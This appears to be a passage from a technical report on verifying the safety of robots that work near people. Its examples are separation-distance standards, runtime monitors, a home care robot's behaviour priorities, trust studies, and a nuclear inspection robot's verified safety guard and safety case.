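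Other researchers have built more detailed models of people. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) mentions one for service robots that uses statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many random runs of a model. Some models of this kind include physical fatigue and several types of human error, and the designer can vary how often each error occurs to see which harms the mission most. *Plenty to FRET About* itself starts from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress and turns the results into formal requirements. It notes that an earlier set of requirement patterns for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human team member.

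Two projects from 2026 try to measure fatigue as it happens. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* uses glasses that record blinking, eyelid closure and pupil size while a person works with a standard robot arm. *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* combines muscle, movement and force sensors worn on the body, but tests the design only on simulated sensor data. It notes that most earlier studies used healthy young volunteers doing isolated muscle contractions in a laboratory. We can learn little from such results about a worker near the end of a shift. A fatigue estimate might justify slowing a robot down, but a regulator could not yet accept it as a reason to let the robot move faster.

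*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) takes a different approach and puts a limit on how often a wrong prediction about a person leads to harm. A camera system predicts the space that the person might occupy in the next moment. A dangerous failure requires both a failed prediction (F) and contact with the robot (D), so

P(D) = P(F) × P(D | F)

The researchers estimate the first probability from recorded human movements. For the second, they replay each failed prediction at random positions around the robot and count the contacts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one prediction in 10,000 fails and one failure in 1,000 leads to contact, which gives one contact in ten million predictions. A system that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so it would have a dangerous failure about every 280 hours. The result also depends on whether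 workers move like the people in the recordings and stand where the replay placed them.

### The distance that standards require

In a handover, the robot and the person have to hold the same object, so distance cannot protect the person. For much other factory work, engineers can offer a simpler guarantee, that the robot will stop before anyone can reach it. The care robot that stopped within half a second was a simplified example. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, gives the full formula for the protective separation distance:

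S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Bricher and Müller (2025) explain the terms in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres per second below that. In an invented example, a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

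| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field unnoticed | 8 × (30 − 14) mm ≈ 0.13 m, for a sensor that detects objects of 30 mm |
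| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.13 m |

The robot must begin stopping while the person is still at least 1.13 metres away. If slower sensing raises the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, this distance increases to 2.95 metres.

Factories usually protect people near a robot with a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses it, or with a laser scanner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with an inner and an outer field. The robot stops if a person enters the inner field and runs at full speed if the outer field is clear. When a person is between the two boundaries, the robot's speed rises steadily with their distance. If the fields end at 1.2 and 2.2 metres, for example, the robot runs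 at half speed when a person is 1.7 metres away.

These methods take up floor space and slow the work down, so researchers are trying to let people come closer. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between robot and person during a stop. They argue that the usual assumption of constant human speed causes unnecessary halts. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) discusses methods that compute every place the robot and the person could reach. These let the robot keep working when the person is only about 0.2 metres away, but the system must measure the person's position continuously.

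Such methods rely more on the sensors. Bricher and Müller tested four neural-network methods for finding people in camera images. With the best one, a screwing task took over 15% less time than with a laser scanner. Within 4 metres of the camera, the methods that recognise individual body parts had depth errors of up to about 15 centimetres, but at 6 metres some errors exceeded half a metre. In certain poses, the cameras did not detect the person. The separation formula has no term for a person whom the sensor misses, so the supplier has to address that risk separately. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and do not present their system as ready for certification.

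Like the care robot's guarantee, the formula holds only if people move no faster than an assumed maximum speed. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* states this assumption and sets the maximum at 2 metres per second.

### Monitoring the distance in a simulated factory

A robot can do its job well and still break the distance rule. In the 2020 Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, each team programmed a simulated robot on an overhead frame to collect parts and put them in trays. The score depended on correct parts, accurate placement and time, so a robot could hit a simulated worker and still get the highest score.

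Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, added a runtime monitor to check the separation distance. It doesn't need the teams' source code, because it reads only the positions and speeds of the robot and the worker, 100 times a second. They wrote the rule as

d_min = k_H (t₁ + t₂) + k_R t₁ + B + δ

Here k_H and k_R are the current speeds of the human and the robot, t₁ is the reaction time (1 second) and t₂ is the stopping time (1.5 seconds). B is the braking distance, which is set to zero, and δ is an extra margin of 2.6 metres. If the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the required distance is 4 + 1 + 2.6 = 7.6 metres. In a test with a sample robot program, the monitor logged an error when the robot was about to hit a worker.

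The demonstration shows that engineers can turn a rule from a standard into an automatic check with a few lines of code. However, this version would have a serious flaw as a safety device because it uses the worker's current speed. When the worker is standing still, the required distance falls to 3.6 metres. If the worker then starts walking towards the robot, the required distance jumps to 7.6 metres and the monitor reports a violation, but the worker can cover 4 metres in the 2.5 seconds the robot needs to react and stop. Assuming a worker speed of 1.6 metres per second at all times would avoid this.

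The simulator also gave the monitor exact positions, which no factory sensor can provide, and the monitor only recorded violations. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the same monitoring tool from observing robots to enforcing rules on them. A monitor's errors matter more once it can stop or redirect a robot. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor with computer-checked proofs that it never lets the robot continue in a situation classed as unsafe, and that it intervenes no more than necessary. The paper reports running the monitor on an assembly example in software, not on a physical robot. As with the unmanned aircraft, the proofs do not cover wrong sensor readings.

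### Standards and law in 2025 and 2026

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The 2011 edition did not cover collaborative robots, which work beside people, but ISO/TS 15066 later did. The new Part 2 includes much of that specification. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, more detailed rules for safety functions and new methods for checking compliance.

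Part 1 now requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A worker reaching for a part while looking elsewhere seems a clear example, and the BERT 2 trials did not include this behaviour. The new edition explicitly excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that deal with the public. A manufacturer could therefore use it for a factory version of BERT 2, but not for a robot that helps residents in a care home.

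In the European Union, robot makers also have to follow machinery law. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) entered into force in July 2023 and is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machines in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. This rule seems to cover a camera system that keeps learning while it protects workers, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training.

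A walking humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so it doesn't fit the existing standards, which assume that a machine becomes safe when it stops or loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a person crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command, and the robot has to come to a balanced standstill.

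Engineers can certify the equipment outside the robot with established methods. In a Siemens reference design, the sensing and decision parts together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours, and engineers can also calculate the failure rate of the two switches that then cut the power. The humanoid has to rely on its balancing software instead of these switches. That software runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for it. The robot may also receive the stop command while one foot is in the air. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a safety rating for the whole system.

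Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids as of August 2026. ISO has been drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Other researchers have trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues point out that this method provides a level of confidence, not a guarantee that a regulator could certify.

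## A robot in the home: what users can rely on and how far they trust it

Unlike the volunteers in the BERT 2 handover trials, who had practised first, someone who lives with a robot may have had no training. They may also want to change what the robot does. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire study this situation in their robot house, a three-bedroom suburban home near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors on its doors, furniture, taps and electrical devices. One of its robots is the Care-O-bot 3, a commercially available "robot butler" with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a voice.

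### Thirty-one behaviours and their priorities

The Care-O-bot chooses among 31 default behaviours. Each has a set of conditions, a list of actions and a priority from 0 to 90. The fridge alert, for example, can run when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the resident. The robot then turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns its light white and announces that the fridge door is open.

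The robot carries out one behaviour at a time. If the conditions for several hold at once, it picks the one with the highest priority. Some behaviours always run to the end, including the fridge alert (priority 60). Others, such as going to the kitchen when the resident asks (priority 40), stop as soon as the conditions for a higher-priority behaviour hold.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, modelled the robot's behaviours and checked the model against four requirements. The robot should go to the kitchen when told to, go to the sofa when told to, offer to watch television with a resident who has been sitting in front of the set for an hour, and register at 5 pm that the resident's medicine is due.

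They modelled the resident in four ways. In the simplest model, the resident picks one of six options each hour between noon and 9 pm, such as moving to the kitchen or doing nothing. The second model replays 21 hours from a log recorded while somebody lived in the house. The third offers 26 activities taken mostly from that log, and the fourth offers 133 combinations of activities that overlap, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine. All four requirements held in every model. The largest model had more than 4 million states, and checking each requirement on it took about 15 minutes.

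These proofs assume perfect sensors, and one of them covers less than its description suggests. Webster and colleagues write that the robot will always remind the resident to take the medicine, but their formula only requires that the robot eventually believe the medicine is due. A robot that formed this belief but never reminded the resident would still satisfy the formula.

### The same requirement, proved and then refuted

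The simplest of the four models had no doorbell, priorities or interruptions. In 2014, Dixon, Webster and colleagues built a model with all three in *The fridge door is open*. Separate variables record the robot's selected behaviour, the step it has reached, its location, its light and its tray position. Sensor readings can change at any moment, so the doorbell can ring while the fridge is open. To keep the model small, the researchers left out delays of a minute or less and divided a one-hour wait into 15-minute steps. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and the model checker NuSMV tested each of seven requirements in 6 to 13 seconds.

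| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the resident doesn't know, the robot eventually announces it in the living room | False | A higher-priority behaviour may run instead |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | True | Nothing can interrupt the alert |
| If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False | A higher-priority behaviour may run instead or interrupt the trip |
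| The same, once the robot has selected the trip | False | A higher-priority behaviour may interrupt the trip |
| If the resident is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot has not had the goal of watching for an hour, it eventually offers to watch too | False | A higher-priority behaviour may run instead or interrupt the offer |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True | Nothing can interrupt the movement |
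| If a fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip, unless it is moving its tray | True | The alert has a higher priority |

The kitchen requirement held for all four models of the resident, but it fails once a doorbell and priorities are added. Giving the resident 133 things to do had not exposed the problem. A buyer who receives such a proof should therefore ask which events the model leaves out, as well as how many states it has.

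The researchers had predicted all seven results, so the checker revealed no unexpected faults. They did find one small bug, a flag that a behaviour set wrongly, but Dixon acknowledges in her 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots* that they found it by reading the rules. She describes the seven checks as at least a sanity check and suggests that testing what people require of the robot would be better.

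One such test comes from the priorities. The medicine reminder has a priority of 50 and allows interruptions, while answering the doorbell has a priority of 70. A visitor who rings at 5 pm can therefore interrupt the reminder, and none of the seven requirements covers whether the robot goes back to it. Another candidate, from Dixon's earlier slides, *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, is that the robot never lowers its tray unless the tray is empty. The rule for lowering the tray checks this first, but the resident could still put a cup on the tray just after the check, so the designers would also need to consider what happens while the tray is moving.

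Whenever someone changes the robot's rules, the engineers have to rebuild the model. Dixon and colleagues did this by hand. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that translates the rules into a NuSMV model automatically.

### When a new rule blocks an old one

Residents' needs change, so *Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) presents a way for older people, carers and relatives to teach the robot new behaviours. On a screen, the user chooses what the robot should do and then when it should do it. The user then presses a button labelled "make me do this from now on" to add the behaviour to the robot's database.

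Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. The robot already has this rule, with priority 50:

- If it is between 5 and 6 pm and the resident has not taken the medicine, remind the resident.

A technically skilled relative, who can set priorities, adds another with priority 60:

- If it is between 5 and 6 pm, wait beside the television.

Each rule makes sense on its own. But whenever the conditions for the reminder are met, so is the condition for waiting, and waiting has higher priority. So the robot will never give the reminder again, and it won't report an error.

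Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built a checker that catches this at the moment of entry. Let P(b) be the set of conditions of behaviour b, and π(b) its priority. Behaviour a *overrides* behaviour b if

P(a) ⊆ P(b) and π(a) > π(b)

In the example, the only condition for waiting is also a condition for the reminder, and 60 is greater than 50. If the priorities are equal, a *interferes* with b. The robot then runs whichever behaviour its database returns first. That order is not guaranteed, so the reminder might work one day and fail the next. Untrained users are more likely to encounter this problem because their version of the teaching system gives every new behaviour the same priority.

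The checker also warns of *potential* conflicts, in which the blocking rule has all the other rule's conditions and at least one more. For example, if the relative's rule applied only when the resident had not taken the medicine and the television was on, it would block the reminder only while the television was on.

Checking the whole database takes less than a second. If the checker finds a conflict, the screen shows both behaviours and the conditions they share. The user can then delete or change a behaviour, or ignore the warning.

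However, the checker compares only two rules at a time, and only when one rule's conditions include all of the other's. Suppose the relative's rule applies between 5 and 6 pm if the television is on, whether or not the resident has taken the medicine. Each rule now has a condition that the other lacks, so the checker gives no warning. A resident who watches television every day from 5 to 6 would still never get a reminder. Koay and colleagues acknowledge that full model checking is more thorough, but chose the simpler check partly because a model checker's counterexamples are hard to explain to residents. The checker also needs a better representation of time to recognise, for example, that "between 10 and 11" falls within "morning".

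Twenty people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots, tested the system. Each played a new technician setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. The instructions contained two conflicts. When the kettle was on, for example, one instruction sent the robot to the kitchen, while another sent it to the sofa to ask Ethel whether she was making tea. Each participant worked with the checker on for one conflict and off for the other.

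| Participants' ratings | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| General usability, out of 100 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| "Helped me resolve inconsistencies", out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| "Helped me understand how behaviours can interfere", out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.45 |

The last two differences are statistically significant. Programming experience made no significant difference, but groups of 8 and 12 people are too small to rule one out. These results are participants' opinions, and the paper does not report how many resolved the conflicts correctly. Even with the checker off, 14 of 20 participants said the system had probably or definitely helped them understand interference. Half of the participants had already seen the warnings by then, but this still suggests that people may overestimate how much they understand.

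### Obeying a robot that makes mistakes

A regulator could learn something from how much users trust robots if people judged robots accurately. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes affect people's willingness to do what it asks. Participants, 40 according to Dixon, met a home companion robot that either worked correctly or behaved in a faulty way, and it then made several unusual requests. Those who met the faulty robot tended to consider it less reliable and less trustworthy, but this did not seem to affect whether they followed its instructions. The nature of the task mattered more, especially whether its effects were irreversible.

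The sample was too small to show that mistakes have no effect on obedience. If each group had 20 people and about 80% obeyed, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points. Still, given the contrast between participants' opinions and their actions, a manufacturer can't assume that residents will protect themselves by ignoring a malfunctioning robot.

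Trust also depends on when mistakes happen. *A matter of consequences* describes two studies. In the first, 154 people responded to an interactive storyboard, and in the second, six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more if they came at the beginning or had severe consequences. Users could therefore trust two robots with the same failure rate very differently if one made its mistakes in the first week. However, the storyboard participants were reacting to a story, and six people are too few to show how large the effect is in a real home.

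Users' confidence in a robot is poor evidence of its safety. They may rate a robot highly because its first month happened to go well, or give a low rating to one that meets its specification because it made a single early mistake. Regulators therefore need to measure reliability separately.

Too little trust can also make a safe robot less useful. The Hertfordshire project *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* starts from the hypothesis that people who find a robot annoying will ignore its alerts or switch it off. Many of a home robot's safety functions are alerts, which work only if someone responds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot gives medicine reminders correctly 99% of the time and the resident acts on 70% of them. The reminders then work only about 69% of the time. Raising the first figure to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point.

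### Guarantees that a resident can use

The promises below would be more useful to a resident than a statement that a model of 130,593 states satisfies a formula, but each needs two kinds of evidence.

| Promise | What engineers can verify | What needs a study with users |
|---|---|---|
| The robot announces its limits | The announced exceptions match its rules | Residents remember the exceptions and allow for them |
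| It gives its reasons | The reason given is the one that triggered the action | The explanation helps residents predict what it will do next |
| The stop control always works | The robot stops in time, whatever it is doing | Residents can find and use the control, even after a fall |
| It protects privacy | Which data leave the house, and when the system deletes them | Residents understand and accept what it records |
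| It follows agreed social and ethical rules | The rules do not conflict, and the robot keeps them | The rules suit the people who live with them |

The supplier can turn the failed kitchen requirement into an honest promise by stating the exceptions. Eight behaviours have a higher priority than the trip to the kitchen, and all of them concern the doorbell, the fridge or the medicine. The supplier could tell the resident, "The robot will go to the kitchen when you send it, unless the doorbell, the fridge or your medicine needs attention first." Engineers could then add this exception to the formula and check it again. They might find that the promise must also mention the resident's other instructions, because several have the same priority as the kitchen trip. The supplier would have to update the promise whenever somebody added a behaviour.

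A robot with explicit rules can report the conditions that triggered an action, for example that it came to the living room because the fridge had been open for more than 30 seconds. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the developers of DAISY, the system for sorting emergency patients, similarly built it around rules specified by clinicians so that people could examine how it reaches its recommendations. Residents will probably also want to know why the robot did not do something, so it should be able to explain, for example, that it missed a trip to the kitchen because the doorbell rang. An explanation that accurately reports what triggered the robot will still mislead residents if the fridge sensor is broken.

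Simple signals can also help. The Care-O-bot's light is yellow while the robot moves, and its rules change the light to white only after the movement is complete. An engineer could check that the light is never white during a movement, but a visitor might not know what the colours mean.

A stop control for the Care-O-bot has to bypass the robot's scheduler and act directly on the motors. If "stop" were an ordinary behaviour, even one with the highest priority, it would have to wait for any behaviour that does not allow interruptions. During a fridge alert, for example, the robot would finish driving to the living room and making its announcement before it stopped. Engineers should test the stop control during every behaviour. Mousavi and colleagues mention two relevant standards, IEEE P7009 on fail-safe design and IEEE P7001 on transparency.

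Better verification can require more intrusive data. The log behind the more detailed models of the resident has 569 entries from about four and a half days. One morning's entries show that the person entered the bathroom at 5:25, used the toilet for 55 seconds and left. The researchers needed such records to make their model of the resident realistic, but many people would not want a supplier or a relative to have them. Engineers could limit the intrusion by keeping the raw log in the house and sending out only the list of activities that the model needs, and they can verify that the software does this. Even that list could reveal an illness, so residents should see an example before they agree.

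### Rules for manners, law and ethics

Requirements for a home robot come from law, medical practice, manners, sympathy and local custom. Researchers call them SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. To check these rules, engineers must state precisely what triggers each one, what the robot must do, by when, and what exceptions apply.

Suppose a family and a care provider agree on these invented rules:

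1. When the resident falls, the robot calls a carer within 2 minutes.
2. While the resident has privacy mode on, the robot contacts nobody outside the house.
3. When the resident falls, the robot asks whether they want help, and waits up to 5 minutes for an answer before it calls anyone.
4. When the resident falls in the bathroom, the robot calls a carer within 10 minutes.

The first two rules look like this in temporal logic, with times in minutes:

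G(*fall* → F[0,2] *call*)

G(*private* → ¬*call*)

A checker can search for situations in which the robot cannot obey every rule. It would find that if the resident falls and privacy mode stays on for the next 2 minutes, the first rule requires a call and the second forbids it. If the resident lies silent, the first rule requires a call within 2 minutes, but the third forbids one until 5 minutes have passed. The fourth rule causes no contradiction, but it is redundant because the first already sets a stricter limit for every room. The redundancy is worth reporting because whoever wrote the fourth rule may have wanted the bathroom to be an exception.

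The family could shorten the wait to 1 minute and allow a call in privacy mode after a fall, with a message that contains only the resident's name and room. The checker can confirm that these changes remove both conflicts, but people have to decide what should happen if the resident answers "no, don't call anyone". The first rule still requires a call, although many people would say that an adult may refuse help. The decision might differ for a resident who has dementia or has just hit their head. A regulator may want to limit what a family can choose.

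Engineers can then verify that the robot's decisions follow the agreed rules, and measure how often its sensors miss a fall or mistake sitting down for one. User studies are needed to find out whether the rules suit the resident. These should include rehearsals as well as interviews, because in the experiment by Salem and colleagues, what people said about the robot poorly predicted how they responded to its requests.

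## A nuclear inspection robot: an independent safety system and the argument put to the regulator

The operator of a British nuclear site has to convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), with a written safety case, that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, whereas a family can largely decide for itself which rules its home robot should follow. Operators could use robots for routine inspection. In a case study from *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a robot drives through areas containing radioactive material and photographs them for specialists to examine, which reduces people's exposure to radiation. The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner.

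In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave this robot two systems. A complex control system works out where the robot is, plans a route and drives. Its methods are probabilistic and sometimes produce unsafe movements, and the researchers do not try to prove it correct. They instead verified a much simpler safety system, which watches for danger and can override the control system.

### A complex driver and a simple guard

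The control system uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of software for building robots. More than 1,250 companies use ROS, and its packages often come without formal verification.

The safety system's only function in the prototype is to stop the robot near an obstacle. The system is a belief-desire-intention agent like the one in the unmanned aircraft, but with one plan instead of 44. If the agent believes that an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop signal and records the belief that the robot has stopped. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the control system and the wheels. It normally passes on every driving command, but after a stop signal it replaces each one with a speed of zero.

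Guarding the robot is easier than proving its navigation correct because the guard has a much simpler task. A proof of the navigation software would have to cover every map, route and sensor error, while the guard only has to check whether the gap ahead is too small, regardless of the robot's destination or the quality of its route. A closely related design is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified fallback takes over when the main system nears the limits of safe operation. According to *GURU* (2026), the same idea has spread to flight control and spacecraft.

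### One requirement, from English to a monitor

The requirement changed a little each time the researchers rewrote it.

| Form | Requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | The robot keeps a safe distance from obstacles | – |
| With a number | If the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately | "Safe" becomes 5 cm, and only detected obstacles count |
| Structured English | Whenever *too close*, the agent shall eventually satisfy *stopped* | "Immediately" becomes "eventually" |
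| Temporal logic | G(*too close* → F *stopped*) | Nothing |
| Formula for the model checker | G(B *too close* → F B *stopped*) | Facts become the agent's beliefs |

A tool called FRET translated the structured sentence into temporal logic. The translated version has no deadline because the model checker, also used in the aircraft studies, cannot handle explicit times.

The checker found that the agent's program satisfies the formula. As with the aircraft, this result covers only the agent's beliefs. The agent records *stopped* as soon as it has sent the signal, even if the brakes fail. The test environment printed in the paper also signals to the agent at random that it has stopped, but never that it is too close. If the full version does the same, the formula's condition is never met, so the formula is true whatever the agent's plan contains. An engineer can rule this out by checking that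 the agent believes *too close* on at least one run.

The researchers then used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, to verify the interceptor's logic. They proved that the interceptor starts with no stop request and stores each new request correctly. They also proved that it sends a speed of zero while a request is active and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The proof covers a short Dafny model, but the robot runs a Python version.

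The Dafny model may also differ from the running program. In the model, a stop request lasts until a message cancels it, but according to the paper, the running program lets the robot drive on when no new stop signals arrive. The robot could then start moving again if the agent crashed just after ordering a stop. Under either design, a crash before the stop signal leaves the robot unprotected, because the interceptor forwards commands by default. In a safer design, the agent would regularly send an "all clear", and the robot would stop whenever one failed to arrive.

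On the robot, the agent serves as the runtime monitor. Supporting code finds the shortest distance in each laser scan and gives the agent the belief *too close* if that distance is under 5 cm. The scanner measures distances from itself, so unless other code corrects for the robot's body, the gap between the bumper and an obstacle will be smaller than the reading.

### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

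The researchers gave the robot a mission with three inspection points and a return to the start. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep its routes away from unsafe areas. The safety system still had to intervene several times. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

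Benjumea and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not report the number of runs, speeds or stopping distances. Even 30 correct stops in 30 runs would support only a failure rate below about 10%. The frequent interventions in simulation show that the guard was useful, but they also show how much the control system depended on it, and a guard that has to act every day needs to be far more reliable than one that acts once a year.

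### What a guard needs in order to work

A guard can only respond to a hazard it can detect. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, separates failures that ordinary monitors easily detect from failures that produce plausible but wrong results. Where the AI has a significant effect on safety, it rates the risk as medium for the first kind and high for the second. A robot about to hit a barrel is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is a robot that mistakes its position and files a photograph of a container in good condition under the number of a corroded one, an error that no distance sensor will detect.

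The guard also has to act in time. A robot moving at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, travels this far before it stops:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, its brakes engage 0.2 seconds after a scan, and it then decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.10 metres before the brakes engage and another 0.125 metres while braking, so it needs 0.225 metres to stop. With a 5 cm limit, it would hit the obstacle at full speed, before the brakes engage. The engineers could raise the limit to at least 23 cm or reduce the robot's speed to 0.17 metres per second. The verified formula is true in all these cases, since the robot eventually stops.

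The third requirement is that the safety system should not fail at the same time as the control system it supervises. Suppose the control system steers too close to an obstacle once every 100 hours, and the safety system fails to respond in one of every 1,000 such cases. If these failures are independent, the robot will hit something about once every 100,000 hours. But if 5% of the close approaches happen because a scanner shared by both systems missed the obstacle, the safety system will miss it too, and the robot will hit something about once every 2,000 hours.

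In the prototype, the two systems share the scanner, the computer and some ROS packages. They use different programming languages, which may protect against some shared software errors but would not help if dust covered the scanner. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and say a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors.

### When stopping is dangerous

The guard also needs a safe state to put the robot in. Standing still is often safe for a slow vehicle, but if the robot stops beside a strong radiation source, the radiation may damage its electronics, and the robot may block a route or need a person to fetch it. If the dose rate there were, hypothetically, 120 millisieverts an hour, a worker who spent five minutes attaching a tow line would receive 10 millisieverts, half of Britain's usual annual limit for radiation workers.

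*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models an inspection robot with a safety system that responds to radiation. In Patrol mode, the robot visits four points at full speed. Above one radiation threshold, it enters Caution mode and slows down. Above a higher threshold, it enters Emergency Retrieval mode, stops and waits for somebody to collect it. The safety system ignores the operator's commands in the last two modes so that nobody can override it unsafely.

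This design has problems that the model checks would not reveal. The researchers intend the lower speed to limit the robot's exposure, but a robot that crosses the same stretch at half speed receives twice the dose. Slowing down reduces exposure only if it helps the robot stop before it reaches a more intense area. In Emergency Retrieval mode, the robot stays where it has just measured critical radiation, and an operator cannot drive it out by remote control. The paper's discussion of regulation describes this mode as an immediate withdrawal, but the robot does not move in either of the paper's models.

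A robot could retreat instead of stopping, as the mine-inspection drone does. Benjumea and colleagues would like their robot to return to a door using waypoints stored inside the safety system. The safety system would then have to track the robot's position and check that the way back is clear, which would make it less simple and harder to verify. They also note that a hardware cut-off could do everything their current agent does. The case for a software safety system therefore depends on these more complicated responses, which nobody has yet verified on this robot.

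### From results to a safety case

To show that an inspection is safe, engineers have to connect the proof about the agent's beliefs to other evidence. Many draw these connections in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) explains its main elements. A goal is a claim about the system, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other elements record the context, assumptions and justifications.

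A small diagram for the inspection robot might have this claim at the top: "The robot will not hit a waste container in this store." A box beside it gives the context, such as the speed limit and the type of floor. Another box gives the assumption that the containers stand still. The strategy, shown below the claim, is to argue the case step by step, from detecting a container to stopping. Arrows lead from the strategy to four smaller claims, each with its evidence underneath.

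| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Evidence in the Safe-ROS study |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects every container in time | Trials with each type of container in the store's conditions | Laboratory tests with cones and barrels, without counts |
| The agent orders a stop whenever a container is too close | A model check of the agent | A model check without a deadline |
| The order overrides the driving commands | A proof about the interceptor | A proof about a model of it |
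| The robot stops before it touches the container | Measured delays and braking distances | No measurements |

The argument works only if all four smaller claims are true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. The top claim also covers only collisions, so a full safety case would need separate branches for radiation, fire and a robot that gets stuck.

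ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a mock case for AI systems that rests on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at first, and it will meet them in the future. The third claim is hard to support with a document that engineers write once, because any software update can invalidate the evidence.

### Updating the argument automatically

Engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a plugin that automates part of this. When somebody saves the robot's properties file, the plugin runs PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the handover study, and rebuilds the part of the argument based on its results. It creates one claim for each property and links it to the formula and the result. Engineers still have to link the results of the study's other model checker by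 hand. Changing only the robot's model does not seem to start the plugin, although this could also make the old results wrong.

Yan and colleagues automate more of the process. An engineer writes each requirement using a template, and a program turns it into a formal property. The requirement then goes to one of two model checkers or a theorem prover, whichever is suitable, and another program inserts the result into the safety case. They applied the method to several systems, including a robot that removes screws and adapts when it finds a new type of screw. If the requirements change, a person has to restate them, but the rest of the update can run automatically.

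Such tools keep the evidence up to date, but they also copy mistakes in the requirements. One property in the study by Abeywickrama and colleagues is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (*warning* ∧ *caution*)]

This formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in Caution mode during warning-level radiation. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored all later ones could satisfy it. A separate check in the same study compares each radiation reading with the speed command that follows, so the robot's model may well be correct. But a safety case that used the description's wording and cited the formula as evidence would claim more than the checker had shown.

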